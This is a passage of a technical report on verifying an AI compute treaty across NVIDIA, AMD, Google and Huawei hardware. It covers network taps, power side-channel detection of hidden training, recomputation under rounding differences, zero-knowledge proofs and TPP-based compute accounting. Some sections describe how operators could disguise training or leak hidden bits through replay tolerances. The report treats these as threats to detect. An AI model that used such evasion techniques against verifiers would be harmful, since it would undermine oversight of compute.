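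### Copper, private protocols and encryption

Splitters do not work on copper. At the speeds of NVIDIA's newest links, an electrical signal fades so much along the cable that a tap has to receive it, reconstruct it digitally and send it on. Cankaya suggests that NVIDIA could redesign its NVLink switch chips to copy some of the traffic to a monitoring port, which would not delay the original traffic. Alternatively, a verifier could insert a retimer, a chip that restores fading signals, if its manufacturer added an output for the copied data. This would not require changes to NVIDIA's chips, but the verifier would depend on the retimer's manufacturer. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds at each hop, and faster links would probably make the delay longer. Cankaya expects either option to take at least a year of work before manufacturing could begin.

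NVIDIA seems unlikely to solve the problem by switching to fibre soon. SemiAnalysis (2025) reported that the company was building optics into its scale-out switches but staying with copper for scale-up.

Copper also makes a treaty unequal. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses fibre for its scale-up network, so American inspectors might be able to split the light between its NPUs. Chinese inspectors couldn't tap the copper links inside an NVL72 rack in a similar way without help from NVIDIA or a retimer maker. Splitting the light would work only if Huawei's links have enough to spare, and nobody seems to have published a calculation. If they do have enough, Beijing could reasonably refuse to let inspectors tap Huawei's scale-up links until NVIDIA's could be tapped too.

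Tapping NVLink would be difficult, and the pattern of traffic alone might not reveal what a server is doing. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers whether it could. The pattern might show how the chips divide up their work, but chips divide work in both training and inference (running a finished model), so it may not distinguish the two. The verifier would also need the contents of the traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes taps on the links between servers as more promising, because those links are slower and have more open specifications.

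Private protocols cause less trouble for hashing than for sampling. A tap can hash data in any format as long as it can find the packet boundaries. The secure cluster interprets the data later, using software that the prover supplies. The tap can find the boundaries on Ethernet, but on NVLink or Huawei's Unified Bus its designers would need the vendor's specification to do so. Sampled blocks also require the vendor's data layout, as memory readings do.

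Encryption is harder to work around. According to Cankaya, Google's TPUs and AMD's Instinct GPUs do not encrypt the links between accelerators, but NVIDIA is moving towards encrypting all its links. If ordinary software on the server holds the keys, the prover can store them and hand them over when the verifier asks for the data. In NVIDIA's confidential computing, the hardware hides the keys from the data centre's owner. If the hardware deletes the keys at the end of a session, neither the prover nor NVIDIA can decrypt what the tap recorded.

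The states could ban this kind of encryption on tapped links. Cankaya argues that customers would lose little, because taps at the edge would expose an operator who tried to send their data out. But the taps would reveal the theft only afterwards, and some customers pay for confidential computing so that the operator never has their data. The alternative is on-die monitoring, which would make verification depend on the vendor again.

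### Telling training from inference by electric current

Power measurements need no protocol and no keys. In each training step, the model processes some data, the software works out how each weight should change, and then it changes the weights. The last part, called the optimiser update, does not happen in inference. It mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power.

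In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) looked for this difference on one NVIDIA H200. They clamped a current probe around the card's power cables and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads such as an idle GPU. A classifier trained on some of the models distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

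Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three, and it caught three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time. The exception mixed inference with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. The classifier caught 48% to 88% of those recordings, depending on the model, until they added a rule that detects the dip during the optimiser update, which raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

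Another method flags any activity that doesn't look like permitted work, rather than trying to recognise training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded an H200 reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle, and the detector learnt what these permitted activities look like. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a day of testing, it also caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid among inference, typically within three seconds.

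The method depends heavily on the first recordings. If inspectors forget to record some kind of permitted work, the detector usually raises constant alarms and they notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recordings, the detector can later miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. In one test, Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, and the detector stopped catching one form of hidden training altogether. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings closely and later run known training jobs to check that the alarm still works. They would also need recordings from several days, since with a reference from a single short session, the detector flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days.

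Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs, each with its own detector, would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but a verifier would have to combine evidence from many GPUs before sending anyone to investigate.

### From one vendor's chips to another's

A classifier can carry over between chips from the same vendor. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used once-a-second readings from NVIDIA's built-in counters, which track quantities such as power, temperature and memory use, on nine GPU models. A classifier trained on eight of the GPU models identified undisguised training on the ninth with at least 99.4% accuracy. Classifiers trained on a single GPU model did less well. Their accuracy stayed above 90% from one data-centre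 GPU to another, but often fell below 50% from a consumer GPU to a data-centre one.

These results do not settle the question for an external meter. The counters come from the chip, so a verifier who used them would have to trust the vendor and prevent the operator from faking the readings. The counters also include memory use and other signals that a clamp on a cable cannot pick up. All nine GPUs came from NVIDIA, so the results do not cover other vendors' chips.

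Kimpson ran two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on the new recordings, which were from the same model of GPU. One missed the best-hidden training run. The other caught it, but also labelled every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. Differences in the workloads and recording settings may explain the failures. A classifier that has trouble moving from one set of H200 recordings to another is unlikely to work on an Ascend without new data. Nobody seems to have published a test of a power classifier on another vendor's chip.

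Kimpson's own method should be easier to extend, because inspectors would follow the same procedure for every vendor, making fresh recordings on each type of chip, and would not need examples of every disguise. It would still need testing on realistic equipment, since Kimpson used one small model on one GPU, a PCIe card with its own power cable. The SXM and OAM modules in most training servers draw power through a shared baseboard, so an external probe might pick up eight accelerators at once.

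### Meters for a whole building

A verifier might also want to know how much work the chips did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show that power alone is a poor guide, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the voltage and even the values being multiplied, all of which the operator controls. They set two limits on hidden work, as a share of what the machine could do in the declared format:

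energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + spare overhead

time limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. Spare overhead is the amount of hidden work an operator could power with energy saved on fans and idle parts. γ is how many times faster the hidden work's number format runs than the declared work's. The smaller of the energy and time limits applies. For example, if declared 16-bit work uses half the capacity of an NVIDIA A100, the operator could use the rest of the time for 8-bit work at twice the speed. The time limit is then 100%, so only the energy limit can lower the overall limit.

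With values measured on A100s, the worst case was 116%. This figure combines the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, which may not all be achievable together. However, the researchers worked out one schedule that would hide at least 41%. The bound falls to 5.9% if the verifier can rerun the declared work under the same conditions and the operator accepts other restrictions, so a meter is much more useful alongside recomputation than alone. Somebody would have to measure all the energy values again for an Ascend.

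The rhythm of a building's power use may be a more neutral signal than its total energy. In a large training run, thousands of chips, whoever made them, calculate in step and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. The detector needs only a meter that takes two readings a second. On simulated data, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

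The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model. These results are promising, but they do not come from a real data centre. The main simulation assumes that power supplies and any batteries between the chips and the meter pass the rhythm on unchanged, and other machinery with a similar cycle can also trigger the detector. The meter also has to be on the site. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the size of an electrical load does not identify a building as an AI data centre, and that an operator can generate its own power off the grid.

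### The pilots at Amodo and Lucid

Two companies are trying to build working systems from such methods. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, written after July 2026, describes a pilot on a rack of NVIDIA H200s that combines network taps with DiFR, a recomputation method. It also describes a testbed at Lucid Computing, a startup that is adding monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the monitoring, has technical authority over the test plan.

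Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first configuration that adds equipment to two existing servers with eight H100s each and tests three claims, including one about where the computing takes place. The institute that hosts the servers runs the attacks, and Lucid does not review its plan in advance. The two sides agree before testing to publish the results, including failures. This is a better arrangement than most early work on verification has had, since the people who build a system are rarely the best at breaking it. Lucid also offers researchers space in a commercial data centre in Sunnyvale, California, to try out power and network monitoring, but does not guarantee them GPUs there.

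Neither company seems to have published results for a complete system by early December 2026. Amodo has published its hashing measurements, and both studies of electric current used recordings from its instrumented H200. These results cover separate parts of the system, and the hashing tests used artificial traffic rather than traffic from a running model.

Every accelerator in these experiments and pilots came from NVIDIA. There seems to be no published tap or power test on Huawei's Ascend or any other Chinese accelerator, or on AMD's Instinct GPUs or Google's TPUs. Tap tests could sensibly start with Huawei's Ethernet scale-out ports, because Amodo's hashing equipment might need few changes to work with them. A power test would need new recordings from an Ascend server, which Chinese researchers are in the best position to make.

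## Recomputing one vendor's workload on another's hardware

The hash from a network tap proves that certain data crossed a cable at a certain time, but not what the chips did to produce the data. An operator could run a forbidden training job, label its traffic as customers' conversations and store every packet unaltered, and all the hashes would match. To test the label, the verifier has to rerun the declared work. If the declared model, given the declared prompt, produces the recorded answer, the operator's account holds for that record.

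Recomputing a workload is difficult because a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when the software always picks the most likely next word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers. A cheat can blame every mismatch on the hardware, or hide messages in the small variations that the verifier has to tolerate.

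### Why the order of addition changes the result

AI chips store numbers in short formats, so they have to round constantly. The 16-bit format FP16 goes up to 65,504, and near that limit it can represent only multiples of 32. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1:

(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

a + (b + c) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

In the second line, b + c should be −65,503. FP16 cannot represent that number, so the chip rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 is lost.

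Each number in the product of two large matrices is a sum of thousands of terms. Chips split these sums into pieces, add the pieces in parallel and then combine them. Different chips split the sums differently, so their rounding errors differ, usually by a tiny amount. But a language model writes by scoring every possible next token, and when the top two are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which token the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

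### What differs between vendors

Some of the differences are in the circuits. According to Badash and colleagues, the matrix units in NVIDIA's A100 add eight products at a time to a running total, while those in the H100 add sixteen at a time and keep one more bit. Both drop the bits that don't fit. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) report in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* that AMD's MI100 adds four FP16 products at a time at full precision, then rounds to the nearest value. They conclude that no software setting can make different vendors' matrix units agree exactly.

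Number formats with the same name can also differ. The 8-bit format E4M3 has a maximum value of 448 on NVIDIA's chips, but AMD's chips use two versions of it, one of which has a maximum of 240. Shorter formats are less reliable across platforms. In *A Case Study of Selected PTQ Baselines for Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a method for compressing models to 4 bits worked on a platform called X2000 but severely reduced the model's accuracy on a Huawei Ascend with identical settings. Compression to 8 bits was reliable on the Ascend.

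Software adds more differences. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and libraries contain many kernels for the same job. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) selected the fastest settings for nine matrix multiplications on each of three NVIDIA GPUs. The selected settings matched across all three GPUs for only three of the multiplications. Huawei's chips depend on largely separate code. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes how the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, replaces substantial parts of the original.

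The choice of kernel also depends on the batch size, the number of requests a chip processes together, because a larger batch makes a larger matrix. Finally, operators divide big models among several chips. Splitting the work within each layer changes the order of addition, because the chips must add up their partial results, but the result stays the same if each chip handles whole layers and passes its output to the next.

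In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Wen, Ma and colleagues measured the combined effect by splicing parts of about 4,000 real models into 100,000 artificial ones and running these on five vendors' chips. They counted two results as equal if the difference was at most 0.0005 plus 0.01% of the value. By that standard, AMD's MI300X matched NVIDIA's H200 in 99.8% of cases, and Huawei's Ascend 910B matched the H200 in about 95%. Some of the disagreements came from flawed implementations of particular operations, so Huawei could presumably close part of the gap. Missing operations stopped more than 10% of the models from running on the Huawei and Apple chips.

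### Replay on the same model of chip

The most direct remedy is to rerun the work on an identical chip with identical software. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested this with unmodified inference software on rented NVIDIA GPUs. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit if five things stayed the same: the model of GPU, the software versions, the number format and its kernel, the number of chips sharing each layer, and the batch size. Two A100s from different cloud companies gave identical results. The content of the other requests in the batch did not affect the results.

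Only the batch size changes while a service is running, so the operator would have to log just one extra number for each batch. This would add almost no overhead.

The alternative is to make results independent of the batch size. *Vosti* (2026) presents an inference system that does this and passed all 5,488 bit-by-bit comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. However, this can slow inference considerably, because the software can no longer pick the fastest kernel for each batch. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a throughput loss of up to 52% for Llama 3 models on H100s with the deterministic mode of SGLang, another inference program. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek reports very little loss with kernels it wrote for its V4 models, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the engineering. For a treaty, logging the batch size looks like the better option.

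Exact replay requires the verifier to have the same kind of equipment as the prover. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes a library whose results are guaranteed to be identical only on GPUs with the same architecture and number of processing units, and only within a single version of its toolkit. Inspectors would need working examples of every accelerator model in the fleet and an archive of old software, though a few of each chip would be enough if they reran only samples.

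### Reproducing another chip's arithmetic

A verifier without the right chip can imitate it in software. Badash and colleagues fed carefully chosen numbers to NVIDIA's matrix units, worked out from the results how the units add and round, and wrote a program that reproduces this arithmetic on an ordinary CPU. The program covers three GPU generations, including those of the A100 and H100, and matched the hardware exactly in 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices.

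The program is extremely slow. It took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Apple desktop chip. An H100 at its peak 8-bit speed would need about 0.07 milliseconds, which makes the program roughly 600,000 times slower. At that rate, one token from a model with 8 billion parameters would take five or six seconds. This is acceptable for a few thousand short samples spread over many CPUs, and Badash and colleagues expect a better-written version to be faster. This method could check a large training run only in small pieces.

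Recomputing a whole model also requires exact imitations of its kernels and of the circuits that calculate functions such as exponentials. Cankaya built these for the L40, L40S, A100 and H100, and checked a complete pass through Qwen 3 4B, a model with 36 layers. One exponential function required a 4-gigabyte table of every possible answer.

Khattak and colleagues have published exact models of the matrix units in AMD's chips from the MI100 to the MI300X, tested on 10 million random inputs. The MI325X, which the US has licensed for export to China, belongs to the same generation as the MI300X, but they did not test it. Their models cover only the matrix units, so somebody would still have to reproduce AMD's kernels.

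The prover could instead use arithmetic that any chip can repeat. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that avoid NVIDIA's matrix units and use its general-purpose cores, which follow a published standard for rounding. The kernels add numbers in an order that depends only on the sizes of the matrices. In seven test cases, an A100, an L40S and an H100 produced identical bits, while an earlier method, LayerCast, did not match across all three GPUs in any of the seven. The new kernels were also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but avoiding the matrix units gives up much of an AI chip's speed. The kernels also don't cover some parts of the model, such as attention.

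In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to training. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s, and anyone can replay a single training step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary CPU and get exactly the same numbers. Their library, RepOps, which *Verde* (2025) introduced, fixes the order of additions in every sum and restricts all chips to arithmetic that the least capable one can match. For instance, Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes every other chip do the same.

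Training ran 5.2 times slower than with standard software on the full cluster. Hashing the model's state after each step, which an audit requires, raised the slowdown to about 6.7 times. The slowdown would have been worse without 8-bit integers, whose sums come out the same in any order, so RepOps can compute them on the fast matrix units. However, the resulting model was somewhat less accurate.

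This slowdown would affect all of an operator's work, whereas imitating a chip slows only the samples that the verifier recomputes. RepOps is also proprietary, and a treaty would need a version whose source code both states could read. Neither project reports tests on AMD, Google or Huawei accelerators.

### Comparison within a tolerance

DiFR, the method in Amodo Design's pilot, accepts that the numbers will differ and measures by how much. Many inference programs choose each token by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce it. The verifier feeds the recorded answer back through the model in one pass, which is faster than writing it again token by token, and calculates a gap for each token:

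gap = (s_v + T × g_v) − (s_r + T × g_r)

Here s is the model's score for a token, g is the noise and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise matters. The letter v marks the verifier's top choice and r marks the recorded token. The gap is zero if the two are the same token, small if they nearly tie, and large if the declared model would hardly ever choose the recorded token.

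Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on A100 and H200 GPUs. When an H200 checked honest answers from an A100, between 97% and 99% of tokens matched, depending on the model. When the operator secretly used a 4-bit version of the model, 92% or 93% still matched. Because these rates are so close, the verifier has to average over many tokens. With 300 tokens, the average gap was larger for a 4-bit sample than for an honest one more than 99.9% of the time.

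Smaller deviations were harder to detect on mismatched GPUs. With the largest model, the average gap could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens. When both sides used H200s, a few thousand tokens were enough. A second version of DiFR compares compressed samples of the numbers inside the model. To detect a subtle form of compression with the same reliability, it needed 0.28 bytes per token between two H200s but 7.25 bytes between an A100 and an H200, about 26 times as much. Both of those GPUs are made by NVIDIA, and the results of Wen and colleagues suggest that comparing an H200 with an Ascend would need a wider tolerance.

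In one small test on other companies' hardware, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to five commercial providers of Llama 3.1 8B and checked the answers against their own copy. Two of the providers, Groq and Cerebras, run such services on chips they designed. Groq's answers were about as close to the reference as an honest service's should be. Cerebras's were further away, probably in part because it used an older prompt format. Replay across vendors can evidently work when nobody is trying to cheat and the software always picks the top token.

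A tolerance also leaves room for hidden messages. Suppose that for one token in a hundred, either of two choices would pass the check, and the operator used each such choice to send one secret bit. The 256-GPU unit in Cankaya's tap calculations produces 385,000 tokens per second, so it could leak about 480 bytes per second, or 42 megabytes a day. That is far too little for a large model's weights but plenty for instructions or research results. *TAO* (2025) proposes to reduce this leeway by setting a separate tolerance for each operation, so that the normal variation of the whole model cannot mask an error in one step.

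### Evidence for each vendor's chips

The published experiments cover the four vendors very unevenly.

| Chip | Exact replay on the same chip | Exact imitation in software | Comparison with another vendor's chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPU | Several GPU models, inference only | Complete pass through a small language model | Baseline for the tests on other chips |
| AMD Instinct | No test found | Matrix units only | 99.8% agreement (MI300X) |
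| Google TPU | No test found | None found | No test found |
| Huawei Ascend | No test found | None found | About 95% agreement (910B) |

Chinese inspectors could therefore already use published code to check some NVIDIA records on their own CPUs. American inspectors have no similar code for Huawei's chips, and Chinese inspectors would have none for Google's. Filling these gaps doesn't require permission from Huawei or Google. Khattak and colleagues worked out AMD's undocumented rounding rules just by running tests on the chips, and a team with access to an Ascend server or a rented TPU could try the same.

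### Using an accelerator that the verifier distrusts

Until such imitations exist, American inspectors who want an exact replay of Ascend work have to run it on an Ascend, but a rigged chip could confirm whatever the operator had recorded. One proposal addresses this by splitting the job between an instructor, a simple device the verifier trusts, and an executor, a fast accelerator the verifier does not trust. The instructor, which could be an FPGA with a small, carefully checked design, sends the executor the declared model and input but not the claimed result. It then compares the executor's answer with the claim.

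An executor that has never received the claim cannot copy it, so it has to do the computation to pass. The executor must have no other connection through which it could receive the answer. Each state would run its own pair of devices.

DiFR's quick check feeds the whole recorded answer to the accelerator, so a dishonest chip could look at each next token and return scores that favour it. To prevent this, the instructor could have the executor generate the answer one token at a time, which is slower, or request something the tokens don't reveal, such as the model's activations at a particular layer.

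Withholding the claim would not help if Huawei built every Ascend to alter its results whenever the input contained a hidden trigger, because the original run and a replay on another Ascend would contain the same alteration. Inspectors could guard against this by repeating some samples on an American GPU, which would reveal large alterations, or in an exact emulation of the Ascend on a CPU, which would reveal alterations of any size.

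### How many records to check

The chance of catching a cheat by sampling, 1 − (1 − p)^n, works out as follows for a violation rate p of 1% and n = 300 random checks:

1 − 0.99^300 = 1 − 0.049 = 0.951

So if all 300 checks come back clean, the verifier can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records are false.

The verifier must sample records at random, so that the prover cannot predict which ones it will check. It must receive the hashes before it chooses, or the prover could correct the records it knew would be checked. A forbidden training run might use 5% of a data centre's computing power but produce only 0.01% of its records, if each of the run's records covers hours of work. The verifier should therefore sample in proportion to computing time, or require records of roughly equal size. Small records also reduce the computation needed for each check.

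If a check catches a false record only half the time, p is effectively 0.005, and 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching at least one. The verifier would need about 600 checks to get back to 95%.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Karvonen and colleagues report much of their accuracy at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 1% of honest records fail, an honest data centre has a 95% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks, the same as the cheat in the first calculation. The verifier would have to count failures instead of reacting to the first one. In 3,000 checks, it would expect about 30 failures from an honest operator and 60 from one that falsified 1% of its records, which is enough to tell them apart. Allowing a tolerance could therefore require ten times as many checks as exact replay. Alternatively, the verifier could use the tolerance as a first screen and repeat each failed check exactly,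 on the type of chip that ran the original workload.

### When one step is random

In experiments with Qwen, Mistral, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models, Cankaya found truly random behaviour in only one kernel, which was for compressed models. A common objection to exact replay is that a single step of this kind prevents everything after it from being reproduced. The kernel used atomic addition, in which many parts of a chip add their results to the same number in whatever order they finish, and that order varies with temperature and memory traffic. Qwen 3 8B gave different results on every run with that kernel, but identical results with another kernel for the same compressed model.

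The objection is therefore weaker than it looks for inference on NVIDIA GPUs, because the parties could agree on a list of permitted kernels. Much apparent randomness comes from missing information. Cooper and colleagues found that one Llama model's standard prompt includes the date. When their tests ran past midnight, the changed date, rather than the hardware, caused up to 37.6% of the prompts to produce different answers on different GPUs.

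The objection is stronger for other chips and for training. Nobody seems to have published a similar search for random steps in Huawei's or AMD's kernels. In training, thousands of chips also combine their results over the network after every training step. Donaghy and colleagues had to fix the order of this exchange too, which made it 3.5 times slower on six servers.

If one step is random, the verifier could still replay the rest of the workload exactly. The operator could save that step's result, and the verifier could check it within a tolerance and then resume the exact replay from the saved numbers. The operator would be able to cheat only in that step, within the tolerance. Saving results takes more storage, so this method suits a few random steps better than a random kernel that the model uses in every layer.

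### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the rerun. The prover does the calculation and produces a mathematical proof that a committed model, given a committed input, yields the recorded output. The verifier can check the proof regardless of who made the chip, and without receiving the model's weights or the customer's data. Standard systems do reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers.

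Generating proofs is still very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite 986 seconds for zkLLM, a system from 2024, to prepare the commitments and another 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama 2 13B. ZKTorch, from 2025, takes about 2,646 seconds per token for the smaller Llama 2 7B. Karvonen and colleagues also repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take 18 days, plus 23 days for commitments.

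That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, but a finished answer can be checked in one pass, as in DiFR. If proving such a pass also took 803 seconds and the operator could reuse its commitment to the model, 300 proofs would take one GPU about 2.8 days. A data centre with thousands of GPUs could spare that time. But today's leading models are far larger than Llama 2 13B, and proofs of training would have to cover much more calculation.

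Proofs don't avoid the rounding problem either. A proof system has its own exact arithmetic, so its result may differ from the one the chip recorded. To prove the recorded result bit for bit, engineers would have to write the chip's rounding rules into the proof. For Ascends and TPUs, they would first have to work out what those rules are. *TAO* describes current proof systems as orders of magnitude too slow for realistic models that use floating-point numbers.

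## Counting compute across GPUs, TPUs and NPUs

Recomputation can confirm that chips did the work their operator declared. To check a limit on AI development, a verifier also has to add up that work, but work done on H200s, TPUs and Ascends has no natural common unit.

A treaty could limit installed capacity, operations performed or useful work. Installed capacity is the rate at which a country's chips could calculate if they all ran at full speed. Operations performed are the multiplications and additions the chips carry out, over a period or for one model. Useful work is what developers get from those operations, such as the amount of text a model has learnt from or the number of answers it has written. Running the chips for twice as many hours doubles the operations but doesn't change the capacity. A better training method can increase useful work without extra operations. Capacity is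 the easiest to check because inspectors can count chips, but they can learn little from the total about what the chips are doing.

The US government has tried to limit the first two quantities. Its January 2025 rule on AI exports included a licence exception that let companies ship chips with a combined "total processing performance" of up to 26.9 million to one recipient each year, according to Export Compliance Daily. The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* lists the rule as defunct, but treaty negotiators would face the same choice of units.

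A treaty would also have to specify whose capacity to count. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If a treaty counted only the chips on a country's own territory, that country's companies could get around the limit by renting computing capacity abroad.

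### Total processing performance

Total processing performance (TPP) is the nearest thing to an official unit. The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the US agency that licenses chip exports:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The basic step of matrix multiplication is the multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of these steps, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because datasheets count each step as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer number being multiplied, so multiplying a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit input counts as a 16-bit operation. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their values.

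A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both have a TPP of 4,800. Many chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so their TPP is the same either way. When the formats give different values, the chip's TPP is the highest of them. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra is rated at about 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives 40,000, and about 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, which gives 60,000. Its TPP is therefore 60,000, but a developer who needs 8-bit numbers can use only 40,000 of that.

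Some chips can also skip multiplications by zero, a feature called sparsity. NVIDIA's GPUs do this when two of every four weights are zero, and the company's datasheets often quote the resulting speed, which is twice as high. TPP uses the speed without skipping, called the dense speed. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, but using the sparse speed would give 31,664.

The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Only dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in advanced chips, count towards the area. Performance density lets the rule cover a powerful processor that a company has split into several small ones, each below the TPP limit. The rule's stricter tier covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The H200's main die measures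 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4.

Performance density can help negotiators decide which chips a treaty should cover, but it can't measure a country's total compute, because it stays the same however many chips the country owns. US licence applicants calculate a total by adding the TPP of every chip, under the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile.

### H100-equivalents and utilisation

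Researchers often express a mixed fleet in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100s that would match it on some measure of performance:

H100-equivalents = sum over chip types of (number of chips × performance of one chip ÷ performance of one H100)

Koopmanschap and Barten equate their 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection with 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is about right for H100s, but Ascends use more electricity for the same arithmetic. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 draws 559 kilowatts, or about 1.5 kilowatts for each of its 384 Ascend 910C chips. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site full of 910Cs would have the 16-bit speed of about 5,200 H100s. Satellites should therefore be able to find a hidden Ascend site with roughly half the computing power of the smallest H100 site they can find.

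Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually achieves, and it connects capacity to operations:

operations performed = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Developers usually report a compute total that counts only the operations a model mathematically requires. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to run the model forwards and four to work out how the weights should change. To save memory, many developers discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can add another two. The chip then performs eight operations for every six the developer reports. A treaty would have to specify which total it limits, since the number of operations performed can be a third larger than the number reported.

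Meta reported 38% to 43% utilisation for its largest Llama 3 model, trained on H100s. In 2025, Huawei reported over 50% for one model trained on Ascends and 30% for another. The second model uses only some of its sub-networks for each token, which makes it harder to keep the chips busy. A model's design can evidently affect utilisation as much as the choice of vendor.

The "GPU utilisation" figure in NVIDIA's management software is the share of time in which at least one program was running on the GPU. It can read 100% while most of the chip's circuits are idle, so inspectors should not confuse it with any of the measures above.

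### An H200, a TPU and an Ascend compared

The table compares three chips using NVIDIA's specifications for the H200 (announced in November 2023), Google's for Trillium (May 2024) and Huawei's 2025 paper on the CloudMatrix 384. The figures are for each chip running 16-bit work for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) at an assumed 40% utilisation.

| | NVIDIA H200 | Google Trillium TPU | Huawei Ascend 910C |
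|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 989.5 | 918 | 752 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 14,688 | 12,032 |
| Operations in 30 days | 1.03 × 10²¹ | 9.5 × 10²⁰ | 7.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Memory | 141 GB | 32 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s |
| H100-equivalents by TPP | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth | 1.43 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

For the H200, the TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, and the number of operations is 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000, or about 1.03 × 10²¹.

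The H200 comes first on every measure. The Ascend has 18% less TPP than Trillium, which puts it third, but it ranks second in memory bandwidth with twice as much as Trillium. Utilisation can also change the order. If the Ascend ran at 50% utilisation, which Huawei says it has achieved with one model, it would perform 9.7 × 10²⁰ operations and overtake a Trillium running at 40%.

A limit on total TPP would therefore allow countries with different chips to have quite different fleets. The old American allowance of 26.9 million TPP would cover 1,699 H200s, 1,831 Trilliums or 2,235 Ascends. Together, the H200s could read about 8,200 terabytes per second from memory, the Ascends about 7,200 and the Trilliums about 2,900.

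These results are weak evidence about the vendors in general. Ironwood, Google's next TPU, has a TPP of 36,912 and a memory bandwidth of about 7.4 terabytes per second, both higher than the H200's. A treaty would need a conversion factor for each chip model.

### Why equal TPP gives unequal results

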